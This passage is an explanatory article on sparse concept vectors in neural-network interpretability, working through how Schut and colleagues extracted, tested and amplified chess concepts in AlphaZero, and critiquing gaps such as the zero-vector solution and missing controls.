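# Sparse concept vectors and how they are used to find transferable concepts

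## What a concept vector is and what "sparse" means

A concept vector is a list of numbers that represents an idea inside a neural network, such as stripes in a photograph or an exposed king in a chess position. Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally, use concept vectors to measure how strongly a network represents an idea while processing an input. A concept vector is sparse when most of its numbers are zero.

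Early researchers mostly used concept vectors to look for ideas that people already had names for. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind and Oxford looked for ideas that people lacked. They extracted sparse vectors from AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program, kept the ones they could teach to a weaker network, and then tried to teach some of those to four grandmasters. They published the journal version in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

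### Activations and the concept score

A neural network processes an input in stages called layers. For a given input, each neuron in a layer outputs one number, called its activation. Just as three numbers are the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space, the activations of thousands of neurons are the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, called the layer's latent space. Each axis of this space corresponds to one neuron, and together the axes form a coordinate system called the neuron basis. The two AlphaZero layers in which Schut and colleagues searched for new concepts each have 256 activations for every square of the board, so each latent space has 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 dimensions.

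To measure how strongly a concept is present in an activation, researchers take the inner product of the concept's vector and the activation, which means they multiply the two lists coordinate by coordinate and add the results. Suppose a layer has three neurons. One chess position produces the activation (2, 0, 1) and another produces (1, 3, 1). Let the concept vector be (1, −0.5, 0). The first position scores 2 × 1 + 0 × (−0.5) + 1 × 0 = 2, and the second scores 1 − 1.5 + 0 = −0.5, so by this measure the concept is more present in the first position. The first neuron's activation is added to the score, half of the second's is subtracted, and the third's has no effect.

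The score has no natural unit. Multiplying the concept vector by ten multiplies every score by ten without changing the ranking of positions, so a score is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other inputs. These comparisons also depend on the length of each activation, so doubling every number in an activation doubles its score even though its direction stays the same. Schut and colleagues remark that a larger inner product means a higher cosine similarity (a closer match in direction), but this holds only between activations of equal length.

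### Where the linear assumption comes from

Scoring with an inner product assumes that a concept's presence increases along one straight direction in latent space. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. An early sign of it came from word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives a reason to expect such directions in other networks too. Most of a network's computation consists of weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly encoded feature in a single step.

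Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, turned the idea into a tool for image classifiers. To get a vector for "striped", a user collects photos of striped things and a second set of random photos, records one layer's activations for both sets, and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary in latent space. Kim and colleagues then tested whether nudging the activation of a zebra photo in the "striped" direction raises the network's score for "zebra". They warned that even a randomly chosen set of photos yields a vector, so they retrained each vector, typically 500 times, against fresh random photos and rejected concepts whose effect on the classification was inconsistent.

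Chess offered a harder test because AlphaZero was trained without human data. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish, a conventional engine, examined 70 million. AlphaZero's strength therefore cannot come from brute calculation alone. It combines a neural network with a search procedure. For each position, the network computes a policy, which is a probability for each possible next move, and a value, which is the expected result of the game. Monte Carlo tree search then explores lines of play, running the network on each new position, to make a better-informed choice of move. The network starts with random settings and, as the system plays against itself, learns to predict both the search's move probabilities and the final result.

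In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in the network. They treated a concept as any function a person can write down that assigns a number to a position, such as whether the player has both bishops or how Stockfish rates the king's safety. For each concept they trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that predicts the concept's value, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. A penalty on the size of the weights kept the probes sparse. The probes could predict many of the concepts. Their accuracy often stayed low for AlphaZero's first 32,000 training steps and then climbed quickly, and within the trained network it usually levelled off after about the tenth layer. McGrath and colleagues concluded that their human concepts had let them examine only the earlier layers, and that understanding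 the later ones would take new methods. Schut and colleagues searched for concepts in those later layers.

### What a linear score can miss or get wrong

A successful probe shows that a layer contains information about a concept, but the network may not use that information. McGrath and colleagues say that methods like theirs capture correlation, not causation. Gupta and Narayanan (2024) give an example in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*. If all the vertical bars in a set of images are red and all the horizontal ones are green, a classifier can learn to use orientation alone, and the concept activation vector for colour will still get a high importance score.

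Some concepts may have no single direction. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish the strong claim that networks represent all features as directions from the weak claim that they represent some features this way. They regard the strong claim as refuted, citing a recurrent network that stores the position of a word in concentric shells and language models that arrange numbers along a spiral. The best-known counterexample comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), which reported that language models place the days of the week around a circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes this shape, using thousands of prompts that are ambiguous between two days ("Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves").

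The weak claim has plenty of support, but evidence for one concept does not automatically extend to the next. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes told black discs from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but told the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. The network encoded the board linearly, but in terms that the first probes had not used. A person looking for unfamiliar concepts in a chess network does not know the right terms in advance.

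Schut and colleagues call their linearity assumption strong and accept that they may overlook concepts with nonlinear representations. This limitation is tolerable because they only need to find a few new and useful concepts. But it means that a failed search would be poor evidence that a concept is absent.

### What counts as a concept

Kim and colleagues define a concept by a set of examples, and McGrath and colleagues define it by a formula. Both approaches require a human to know the concept first. Schut and colleagues needed a definition that could include ideas nobody has named, so they defined a concept as "a unit of knowledge".

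Knowledge here means useful information, which in machine learning is information that helps to solve a task. A unit must be minimal, meaning concise and free of anything irrelevant. The paper's example is a beak. A person or an algorithm can be taught what a beak is and can then use that knowledge to identify birds (in the preprint) or the beaks on them (in the journal version). A "concept" that combined the beak with the branch the bird was sitting on would not be minimal, however well it worked on a given set of photos.

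Of the many ways to test this definition, Schut and colleagues chose transfer. If they can pass a concept on to another agent and this helps the agent solve a task, they take the concept to be both useful and self-contained. The test bears more directly on usefulness, because a student who learns "beak on a branch" rather than just "beak" will still get better at spotting birds in trees. Schut and colleagues therefore also pursue minimality by preferring sparse vectors.

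### Transfer to a student, to new inputs and to other models

A concept is transferable if a student, either another network or a human, can learn it from examples and use it on new cases. Schut and colleagues measure success by how often the student picks the same move as AlphaZero. They do not check whether a student network forms a similar vector, and no such check is possible with a human grandmaster.

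Researchers also speak of transfer when a vector derived from one kind of input still works on another. Vectors often fail to transfer in this sense. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, reached 75% accuracy on one test of analogies like the king and queen example but fell below 30% on a larger and more varied test. Similarly, a chess concept could be easy to teach with middlegame positions but be no help in endgames.

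Recurrence means that the same feature appears in separately trained models. Elhage and colleagues note that many networks contain neurons responding to the same properties, such as curves in images. AlphaZero gives some reason for caution about expecting recurrence. McGrath and colleagues trained it several times from different random starting points and compared how four of the resulting networks responded to the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening. Two of them gave a knight move about 90% of the probability, and the other two gave nearly as much to a pawn move that experts consider equally good. The networks could prefer different moves and still share the same concepts, but a concept found in one training run may have no counterpart in the next, which would not make it any harder to teach.

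### Sparse vectors and sparse codes

The word "sparse" causes more confusion because two different methods use it. A sparse concept vector has few non-zero coordinates in the neuron basis. For example, in a layer with six neurons, the concept vector (0, 0, 1.5, 0, 0, −1) gives a score that depends only on the third and sixth neurons. The activation can still be non-zero everywhere. The activation (2, 1, 3, 1, 4, 2) scores 1.5 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 2.5, and changing the other four values would not change that score. A sparse vector can also represent a common concept. One with two non-zero coordinates can give a high score on half of all chess positions.

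A sparse code describes one activation as a sum of a few vectors drawn from a large dictionary. For example, a small dictionary for three neurons might contain five directions, the first being (1, 1, 2) and the fourth (2, 1, −1). The activation (5, 4, 5) equals three times the first direction plus the fourth, so its code is (3, 0, 0, 1, 0). The code is sparse because three of its five entries are zero, even though both directions it uses have nonzero values for every neuron. Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn such a dictionary from many activations and produce sparse codes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces them back to decades of research on sparse coding.

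Both methods rest on the linear assumption that each concept has its own vector and that an activation is the sum of the vectors of the concepts present (*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, 2026). They differ in where zeros are expected.

Whether a concept vector is sparse depends on the choice of axes. The vector (1, 0) has one non-zero coordinate, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes its coordinates to (0.71, 0.71) or (0.71, −0.71), depending on the direction. Expecting concept vectors to be sparse in the neuron basis therefore assumes that the neurons' axes are special in some way. Elhage and colleagues argue that they are wherever a network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, because this encourages features to line up with neurons. AlphaZero's layers apply such a function, which replaces negative outputs with zero. *Finding Neurons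 in a Haystack* (2023) supports the argument with evidence from language models, where it found that individual neurons predicted features better than random combinations of neurons did.

### Superposition

However, a network may have more features to store than it has neurons, which works against giving each feature its own neuron. The network can fit them in by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and spread them out like the corners of a pentagon.

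Directions that are not at right angles interfere with one another. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 produces a score of about 0.31 for each neighbouring feature, even if that feature is absent. The network can tolerate this interference as long as few features are active at once. In higher dimensions the overlaps can be much smaller. An n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) shows that a layer can hold exponentially many features relative to its number of neurons, even if a simple linear readout has to recover each one.

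Concept vectors can be sparse even when a model uses superposition. Elhage and colleagues call a layer "partially basis aligned" when each of its feature directions involves only a few neurons, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* argues that language models implement superposition in roughly this way. In its measurements, one to five neurons usually stood out as predictors of a feature, but the top 50 all predicted it well. This suggests that a vector with five non-zero coordinates could detect such a feature reliably and still miss most of the neurons that carry it.

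## Solving for a sparse concept vector

Schut and colleagues solve an optimisation problem for each concept to find a vector with few non-zero coordinates. Among the vectors that score a set of examples correctly, they look for the one with the smallest L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates. For instance, the vector (0, 0, 1.5, 0, 0, −1) has an L1 norm of 2.5. Minimising this sum tends to set many coordinates to exactly zero.

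The simplest case is a static concept, which a single position either has or lacks, such as the presence of a bishop. Schut and colleagues wanted to find plans that unfold over several moves, and they used static concepts only to check that the method could recover ideas people already know.

### From labelled positions to inequalities

The 2023 preprint, subtitled *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, starts with a set of positions that contain the concept and a set that do not, and matches them in pairs. Running AlphaZero's network on pair number i gives two activations at the chosen layer: zᵢ⁺ for the position with the concept and zᵢ⁻ for the position without it. The concept vector v has to score the first at least as high as the second:

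minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·zᵢ⁺ ≥ v·zᵢ⁻ for every pair i

Here ‖v‖₁ is the L1 norm. Subtracting the right-hand side from the left turns each constraint into v·dᵢ ≥ 0, where dᵢ = zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻ is the difference between the two activations. Anything that contributes equally to both activations cancels, so how the pairs are made matters a great deal.

For a chess piece such as the rook, Schut and colleagues took 100 positions from grandmaster games that contained the piece and paired each with a copy that had the piece removed. The two boards are otherwise identical, so the difference in activations reflects the missing piece and its consequences. Concepts taken from Stockfish, such as king safety, could not be removed so easily. Instead, they computed each concept's value for 30,000 positions, treated the top 5% as having the concept and the rest as lacking it, and paired positions from the two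 groups at random. Two random positions differ in hundreds of ways unrelated to the concept, and these differences average out only over many pairs. The cut-off is also arbitrary, since a position just below the top 5% counts as lacking the concept even though it has it almost as strongly as a position just above.

The pairwise condition is weaker than the condition a classifier must meet. Suppose that in one pair the position with the concept scores 5 and the one without it scores 4, while in another pair the scores are 2 and 1. The vector ranks both pairs correctly, but no single threshold separates the positions with the concept from those without it, because one without it scores 4 and one with it scores 2. A vector can therefore rank similar positions correctly even if its score for a new position doesn't show whether that position has the concept.

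For the static case, the journal article instead suggests requiring v·z ≥ 0 for each position known to contain the concept, and it mentions no negative examples. This constraint alone does little to identify the concept. AlphaZero's activations are never negative, so any vector without negative coordinates satisfies it for every position, whether or not the concept is present. The article says only that one "may require" the constraint, which is best read as an example of the kind the method accepts. For the concepts it actually searches for, the article compares pairs, as the preprint does.

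### The zero vector

A more basic problem is that the zero vector solves both versions of the program. It gives every position a score of 0, and 0 ≥ 0, so it satisfies every constraint. Its L1 norm is 0, lower than any other vector's, so the program as written always returns this vector, which represents no concept.

Excluding the zero vector would not help, because the program has no smallest non-zero solution. If v satisfies the constraints, so does v/10, which has a tenth of the norm, and dividing by 10 again always gives a smaller norm.

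The usual remedy is a margin, a fixed positive amount by which each positive example must outscore its partner:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·dᵢ ≥ 1 for every pair i

With a margin of 1, the zero vector fails every constraint, and shrinking a vector eventually breaks one. The choice of 1 is a convention. A margin of 10 would multiply the solution by ten without changing its direction, and the scale doesn't matter because concept scores have no natural unit. One can instead set the L1 norm to 1 and maximise the smallest gap between the members of any pair, which gives the same direction.

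Neither the preprint nor the main text of the journal article gives a margin or a fixed size. However, the reported results show that the vectors were not all exactly zero. A zero vector would also satisfy every constraint on new positions and score perfectly, whereas the Stockfish concepts averaged about 0.76. Schut and colleagues probably used a margin or some other normalisation in their code and left it out of the formula. A less attractive possibility is that they used neither, and the solver stopped within rounding error of zero and returned tiny vectors whose directions depended partly on how the algorithm happened to run. Anyone trying to reproduce the method has to choose a way to rule out the zero vector, and different choices can produce different vectors.

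The same gap appears in a later adaptation of the method. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, searched for human concepts in a chess network that plays without search. They replaced the strict constraints with a penalty, minimising

λ‖v‖₁ + the average over pairs of ReLU(v·zᵢ⁻ − v·zᵢ⁺)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a pair adds to the loss only if the vector ranks it in the wrong order. λ sets how much weight sparsity gets. Neither term can be negative, and both are zero when v = 0, so the zero vector again minimizes the loss. The penalty for a pair is zero as soon as the positive example is ahead by any amount, so the loss doesn't reward a wider gap, although the paper describes it as "maximizing the margin".

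Lomasov and colleagues nevertheless obtained vectors that distinguished concepts well above chance. They optimised the loss in batches, and a vector that has not yet shrunk to zero can still point in a useful direction. But its direction may then depend on where the optimisation started and when it stopped.

Replacing the penalty with ReLU(1 − v·dᵢ) restores the margin, because a zero vector then incurs a penalty of 1 for every pair. Zero is still an optimal solution if λ is too large, specifically whenever every coordinate of the average difference has an absolute value of λ or less. In that case, no neuron distinguishes the pairs well enough to outweigh the λ penalty on its weight.

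### Turning the problem into a linear program

With the margin in place, the problem becomes a linear program, meaning that the quantity to be minimised and all the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. Such problems are among the best understood in optimisation. The only obstacle is the absolute value in the L1 norm, and a standard trick removes it. Write v as the difference of two vectors with no negative coordinates, v = p − q, where p holds the positive parts of v and q the sizes of the negative parts. The vector (3, −2, 0) becomes p = (3, 0, 0) and q = (0, 2, 0). The program is then

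minimise the sum of all pⱼ + qⱼ
subject to (p − q)·dᵢ ≥ 1 for every pair i, with all pⱼ ≥ 0 and qⱼ ≥ 0

The vectors p = (5, 0, 0) and q = (2, 2, 0) also give v = (3, −2, 0), but their entries add up to 9 instead of 5. They are not the minimum, because subtracting 2 from the first coordinate of both leaves v unchanged and lowers the total. The same reduction works whenever p and q are both positive in a coordinate, so at the solution the sum equals the L1 norm of v.

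For a layer with 16,384 activations, this gives 32,768 unknowns and one constraint per pair, which ordinary software can handle. Schut and colleagues used cvxpy, a general-purpose package for convex problems. Because the problem is convex, any solution that small changes cannot improve is the best overall, so a solver that runs to completion will find an optimal solution. There may still be ties. If two neurons always had identical activations, the solver could put the weight on either one, or split it between them, without changing the objective value.

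When a linear program has a solution, it also has an optimal one with no more non-zero coordinates than there are constraints. With ten pairs, the vector therefore needs at most ten of the 16,384 neurons. A small training set will produce a very sparse vector even for a concept that the network spreads over thousands of neurons.

Strict constraints have a drawback of their own: one mislabelled pair can make the program impossible to solve. If the differences for two pairs point in exactly opposite directions, no vector can rank both correctly with a margin. The standard response is to allow each pair i to miss its margin by some amount ξᵢ and to charge for the shortfall:

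minimise ‖v‖₁ + C × (the sum of all ξᵢ) subject to v·dᵢ ≥ 1 − ξᵢ, with all ξᵢ ≥ 0

A large C favors ranking nearly every pair correctly, while a small C allows more errors in exchange for a smaller norm. The printed formulas do not allow for errors. This could matter for the Stockfish concepts, where the top 5% of 30,000 positions gives up to 1,500 pairs. One of the layers that Schut and colleagues tested has only 64 activations, and a vector with 64 adjustable numbers may be unable to satisfy that many noisy constraints.

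### An example with three neurons

A small case shows what the L1 norm does to the answer. Take a layer with three neurons and two pairs of positions. In the first pair, the position with the concept has the activation (3, 2, 1) and its partner has (1, 1, 1), so the difference is (2, 1, 0). In the second pair the activations are (2, 1, 3) and (0, 1, 2), and the difference is (2, 0, 1). With a margin of 1, the vector v = (v₁, v₂, v₃) has to satisfy

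2v₁ + v₂ ≥ 1 and 2v₁ + v₃ ≥ 1

The vector with the smallest L1 norm is (0.5, 0, 0), which meets both constraints exactly and has a norm of 0.5. A smaller norm wouldn't work, because the largest number in either difference is 2, so a vector with an L1 norm of s can give a gap of at most 2s. A gap of 1 therefore requires a norm of at least 0.5.

Now suppose we minimise the ordinary length of the vector instead, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The two constraints are symmetric in the second and third neurons, so the shortest vector gives both the same weight t. Meeting the constraints exactly then requires v₁ = (1 − t)/2. The squared length is (1 − t)²/4 + 2t², which is smallest at t = 1/9, giving the vector (4/9, 1/9, 1/9). Its length is about 0.47, slightly less than the sparse vector's 0.5, but its L1 norm is larger, at 0.67, and it uses all three neurons.

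The difference arises because squaring makes small weights count for very little. If the second and third neurons in (0.5, 0, 0) each get a tiny weight ε, the first neuron's weight can fall by ε/2 without breaking a constraint. This change increases the L1 norm, adding 2ε and removing only ε/2. But it reduces the squared length when ε is small, because the two new weights add only 2ε², while the reduction in the first weight removes about ε/2. Minimising length therefore spreads a little weight across every neuron that helps satisfy the constraints.

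In three dimensions, the vectors that satisfy both constraints form a region that does not include the origin. Minimising a norm is like inflating a shape centred on the origin until it first touches that region. For ordinary length, the shape is a sphere, which has no corners and touches the region at the point closest to the origin. For the L1 norm, it is an octahedron with its six corners on the axes. The corners stick out, so one of them often touches the region first, which gives a vector with only one non-zero coordinate.

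The octahedron can also first touch the region on an edge. If the differences had been (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the vector would have needed weight on both of the first two neurons, and the octahedron would have touched the region at (1, 1, 0), which is on an edge. The method finds the vector that fits the examples with the smallest sum of absolute weights, and this vector is sparse only if a few neurons are enough to fit them.

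Either vector can be better at ranking new positions. If the concept shows up only in the second and third neurons, a third pair might have the difference (0, 1, 1). The sparse vector scores both positions the same, while the spread-out one ranks them correctly with a gap of 2/9. If the difference is instead (1, −3, −2) because the second and third neurons have responded to something else, the sparse vector ranks the positions correctly with a gap of 0.5, while the spread-out one ranks them in the wrong order with a gap of 1/9. We need more examples to find out which neurons reliably track the concept.

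### Accuracy on held-out positions

Fitting the training examples proves very little in a space this large. Suppose there are 80 pairs and 16,384 neurons. Unless some of the differences are combinations of others, there will be a vector that ranks all 80 pairs correctly, and there would still be one if somebody had assigned the labels by flipping a coin. Schut and colleagues therefore set aside 20% of the examples, computed the vectors from the rest, and measured how often the constraints held for the examples they had set aside. The results for four layers were:

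| Concepts | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Stockfish concepts | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Strategic puzzles | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Openings (general) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Openings (individual lines) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Layer 19 is the last layer before the network splits into two branches. Layers 20 and 21 are in the branch that estimates the game's result, and layer 23 is in the branch that proposes moves.

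A random vector would score 0.5 on average. If a vector v ranks a pair correctly, −v ranks it incorrectly, and a random vector is equally likely to be either one. The average of 0.76 for the Stockfish concepts is therefore about halfway between chance and a perfect score.

The printed constraint uses ≥, so a tie counts as a success. If a sparse vector uses only a handful of neurons and all are inactive in both positions, both positions score 0 and the vector passes without detecting anything. Such ties would push the chance level for sparse vectors above 0.5. Also, 0.5 is only an average over random vectors, and a single random vector can score far higher or lower. If removing a rook changed the activations in nearly the same way every time, almost any vector would rank either nearly all of the rook pairs correctly or nearly none. A fair comparison would include the range of scores that random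 vectors of equal sparsity achieve on the same pairs.

The averages also conceal large differences between concepts. All five pieces scored 1.0 at layer 19, but the Stockfish concepts ranged from 0.0 to 1.0. Mobility, which measures how freely the pieces can move, scored 1.0 for White alone and for Black alone, but only 0.7 to 0.8 for the difference between the two sides. For bishops, the difference scored 0.6 to 0.7. Comparisons between the players seem harder to detect with a sparse vector than facts about one player.

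The scores of 0.0 are stranger, because a vector that fails every held-out pair does far worse than chance and would be perfect if its sign were reversed. This happened at layer 19 for one version of White's king safety, which combines a middlegame value and an endgame value according to the stage of the game. The middlegame value alone scored 1.0 at that layer, and the combined version scored 1.0 at the other three layers. Two of the measures for Black's knights also scored 0.0 at layer 19. If a concept had ten independent test pairs and each were a coin flip, all ten would fail only about once in a thousand tries. Possible explanations include a mistake in the labels or the pairing and a test set with very few distinct pairs.

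The strategic puzzles come from the Strategic Test Suite, which has 100 positions for each of 15 themes, such as knight outposts and open files. Schut and colleagues dropped one theme because of a formatting problem. The remaining themes' individual scores at layer 19 average about 0.99, but the summary reports 0.92. Differences in how the data was split may explain the mismatch, since the preprint gives an 80/20 split in its main text and a default of 90/10 in its appendix.

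Whichever figure is right, it does not measure how well a vector detects a static theme such as a knight outpost. The positive and negative examples for these puzzles are better and worse lines of play from AlphaZero's search, not positions with and without the theme. A vector that only tracked how well the player was doing could rank these pairs correctly for every theme. The piece experiment has a similar weakness, because removing any piece also reduces the total number of pieces. A vector that counted pieces would therefore pass the tests for rooks, bishops and pawns. Testing the rook vector on pairs that differ only by a bishop would show whether it detects rooks specifically.

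High held-out accuracy is still a useful filter. When Schut and colleagues later used human concepts to help interpret the new concepts, they kept only human concepts that scored above 0.90, which excludes the Stockfish concepts that failed.

### How many examples the method needs

Labelled examples are scarce for most concepts, so Schut and colleagues also measured how accuracy depends on the size of the training set. For pieces, about 10 examples often gave nearly the same accuracy as the full set. They averaged these results over 10 random seeds and report similar results for the strategic puzzles.

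The way the piece pairs are built makes it easier to choose among 16,384 neurons with only ten examples. If removing a queen has a similar effect on the activations in most positions, the first few differences contain most of the information needed to find the vector. The preference for sparsity also helps, because it stops the vector from using thousands of irrelevant neurons to fit the quirks of individual positions. The Stockfish positions are paired randomly, so they lack the first advantage, and the result for pieces does not show that ten examples would be enough for them.

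The vectors did somewhat worse at layer 20 than at layer 23. Schut and colleagues suggest that the branch that estimates the result may no longer keep each piece separate, and may, for example, represent bishops and knights together as "light pieces". This could well be true, but it would not lower the score by itself, because a position that has lost its bishop has fewer light pieces, and a vector for light pieces would still rank the bishop pairs correctly. Layer 20 is also the layer with only 64 activations, so it has less information from which to build a vector.

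### Amplifying a concept

To find out whether AlphaZero actually uses these concepts when it chooses a move, Schut and colleagues changed the activations and watched what happened to the moves. They call this concept amplification. For an activation z and a concept vector v, the altered activation is

z̃ = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖/‖v‖)v

where ‖·‖ is ordinary length. The factor ‖z‖/‖v‖ rescales the concept vector to the same length as the activation. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original activation to replace, and β sets how large the replacement is.

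Schut and colleagues tried this on the strategic puzzles, which come with lists of correct moves. For each theme, they counted how often the network's top move was correct, first with the original activations and then with the altered ones, and reported the relative change. Going from 60 correct answers to 63, for example, would be a 5% improvement. They used the network's move probabilities without any search, and made the change at layers 18, 19 and 23 in turn. Amplifying a theme's vector could improve performance on that theme's puzzles, and vectors with higher held-out accuracy gave larger improvements. They take this as evidence that held-out accuracy is a good measure of whether a vector captures the meaning of a concept.

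This result is hard to interpret because the formula mostly shrinks the activation. The researchers set β to 0.01 after trying a range of values, so with α = 0.5, the altered activation is half of the original plus a concept vector only 0.5% as long as the original.

For the concept vector (0.5, 0, 0) from the example above and the activation (3, 4, 0), which has a length of 5, setting α = 0.5 and β = 0.01 gives the altered activation (1.5, 2, 0) + (0.025, 0, 0) = (1.525, 2, 0). This turns the activation slightly towards the concept vector, raising their cosine similarity from 0.600 to 0.606, but the concept score falls from 1.5 to about 0.76. In general, this "amplification" raises the concept score only if the initial cosine similarity was below β. With β = 0.01, the activation and the concept vector must have been almost at right angles or pointed away from each other.

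Shrinking an activation can change the network's move even if no concept is involved. Neural networks usually add constants at each layer, and these do not shrink with the activation. The constants then have a relatively larger effect on the output, which can change which of two closely scored moves ranks first. If every later layer consisted only of weighted sums and ReLU functions, halving the activation would halve all the outputs and leave the top move the same.

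The added vector is not necessarily negligible, though, because a sparse vector concentrates its length on a few coordinates, while an activation's length is spread over 16,384. The sparser the vector, the more it changes each neuron it affects. If v had a single non-zero coordinate, the settings above would increase that neuron's activation by about 64% of the layer's typical (root-mean-square) value. If v spread its weight evenly over 100 neurons, each would change by about 6% of that value.

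Schut and colleagues compared several values of β on two randomly chosen themes, and the results offer some evidence about which part of the intervention matters. Increasing β above 0.01 never improved the results at any of the three layers. At layer 19, the score was 60.42 with β = 0.01, 60.17 with β = 0.25 and 55.83 with β = 2. At layer 23, it fell from 59.42 with β = 0.01 to 40.33 with β = 2. If adding the concept were what helped the network, one might expect a larger β to help more, at least up to a point. But the useful range of β may be very small, and anything larger may disrupt the network.

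Three controls could show what causes the benefit of amplification. Setting β to 0 would show the effect of shrinking alone. Replacing v with a random vector of the same length and sparsity would show whether any small push has the same effect. Using the vector for a different theme would show whether the benefit is specific to the concept. The preprint reports none of these controls for amplification, although it uses random vectors as a baseline in its experiments on teaching concepts to another network.

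The link between accuracy and improvement is the best argument that the vectors themselves contribute something, because shrinkage does not depend on how good a vector is. But the groups of vectors with different accuracy may also contain different themes. If shrinking the activation helps most in the themes with accurate vectors, the same pattern would appear. The preprint also describes using the same 100 positions per theme to find the vectors and to test them, so some of the improvement may come from testing the vectors on positions they were fitted to.

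## Finding the concept behind a plan

People can only use labelled positions to find concepts they already know how to label. To look for unfamiliar ones, Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's ratings of different lines of play instead of labels. When its search rated one line above another, they assumed that some concept explained the difference and computed a sparse vector that gave the higher-rated line a higher score.

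A vector found this way represents a dynamic concept, which appears in a sequence of positions rather than in a single one. In one example, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen to c1 and starts regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board. The regrouping is slow and takes pressure off the black king, but AlphaZero's search finds no other plan that keeps White's advantage. The purpose of the queen move would be hard to guess from the position right after it.

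### What the search records

In AlphaZero's search tree, each node is a position and each edge is a legal move. *AlphaViT* (2024), which describes a related game-playing system, lists the four numbers that AlphaZero stores for each edge: how many times the search has visited it (N), the total of the values those visits returned (W), their average (Q = W/N), and the probability the network gave the move before any search (P).

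Each simulation starts at the current position and works its way down the tree, always taking the move with the highest score. For Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero, Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, gives the score as

Q + c × P × √(visits to all moves from this position) / (1 + N)

The first term is larger for moves that have turned out well so far. The second is larger for moves to which the network assigns a high probability but which the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets the balance between the two terms. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the search updates every edge on the path to it. Suppose three visits to an edge returned 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, so that W = 0.9 and Q = 0.3. If a fourth visit returns −0.1, W falls to 0.8 and Q to 0.2.

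When the simulations finish, AlphaZero plays the most visited move. A move with only two visits can have a high average by luck, but a move gets hundreds of visits only if it keeps looking good.

### Contrasting two lines of play

A rollout is one line of play in the tree. The chosen rollout follows AlphaZero's preferred moves for both sides down to some depth T, where each move by either player counts as one step. A worse rollout starts from the same position but takes a path with a lower value or fewer visits. Running the network on every position gives the activations zₜ⁺ for the chosen rollout at depth t and zₜ⁻ for the worse one. The concept vector then comes from the same L1 program as before:

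minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every t from 1 to T

As with static concepts, the program needs a margin to rule out the zero vector. Positions at equal depth make fairly clean pairs, since both are the same number of moves from the same starting point and have the same player to move.

The inequality has to hold at every depth, which limits what the program can find. Suppose a plan gives up a pawn at once and wins a knight eight moves later. The player's material is lower for most of the rollout, so a vector that measures material fails the inequality, even though the plan's purpose was to win material. The program favours concepts that the plan strengthens from its first move and keeps stronger throughout.

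### Worse rollouts that branch off later

A single contrast leaves a great many possible vectors. Schut and colleagues therefore added worse rollouts that follow the chosen one for a few moves before leaving it. Writing j for the number of shared moves, the full program is

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ,ⱼ⁻ for every depth t and every branching point j

Suppose a plan first wins a pawn and then opens a file for the rooks. A worse rollout that branches off after the pawn is won also has the extra pawn, so the contrast between the two depends on the open file. Schut and colleagues expected the additional rollouts to reduce noise and make a single vector less likely to mix several concepts.

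They set the limit on branching points at T − 5, to keep the rollouts deep enough. In the convention of the article's diagram, a rollout of depth 10 then has five branching points, after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 moves. Five worse rollouts with ten depths each give 50 inequalities. But ten of these compare a position with itself, because the two rollouts have not yet separated, and they reduce to 0 ≥ 0. Anyone who adds a margin has to delete them, since no vector can score a position higher than itself. That leaves 40:

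| Shared moves | Who departs from the chosen line | Inequalities, both players' positions | Inequalities, first player to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First player | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | Opponent | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | First player | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | Opponent | 7 | 4 |
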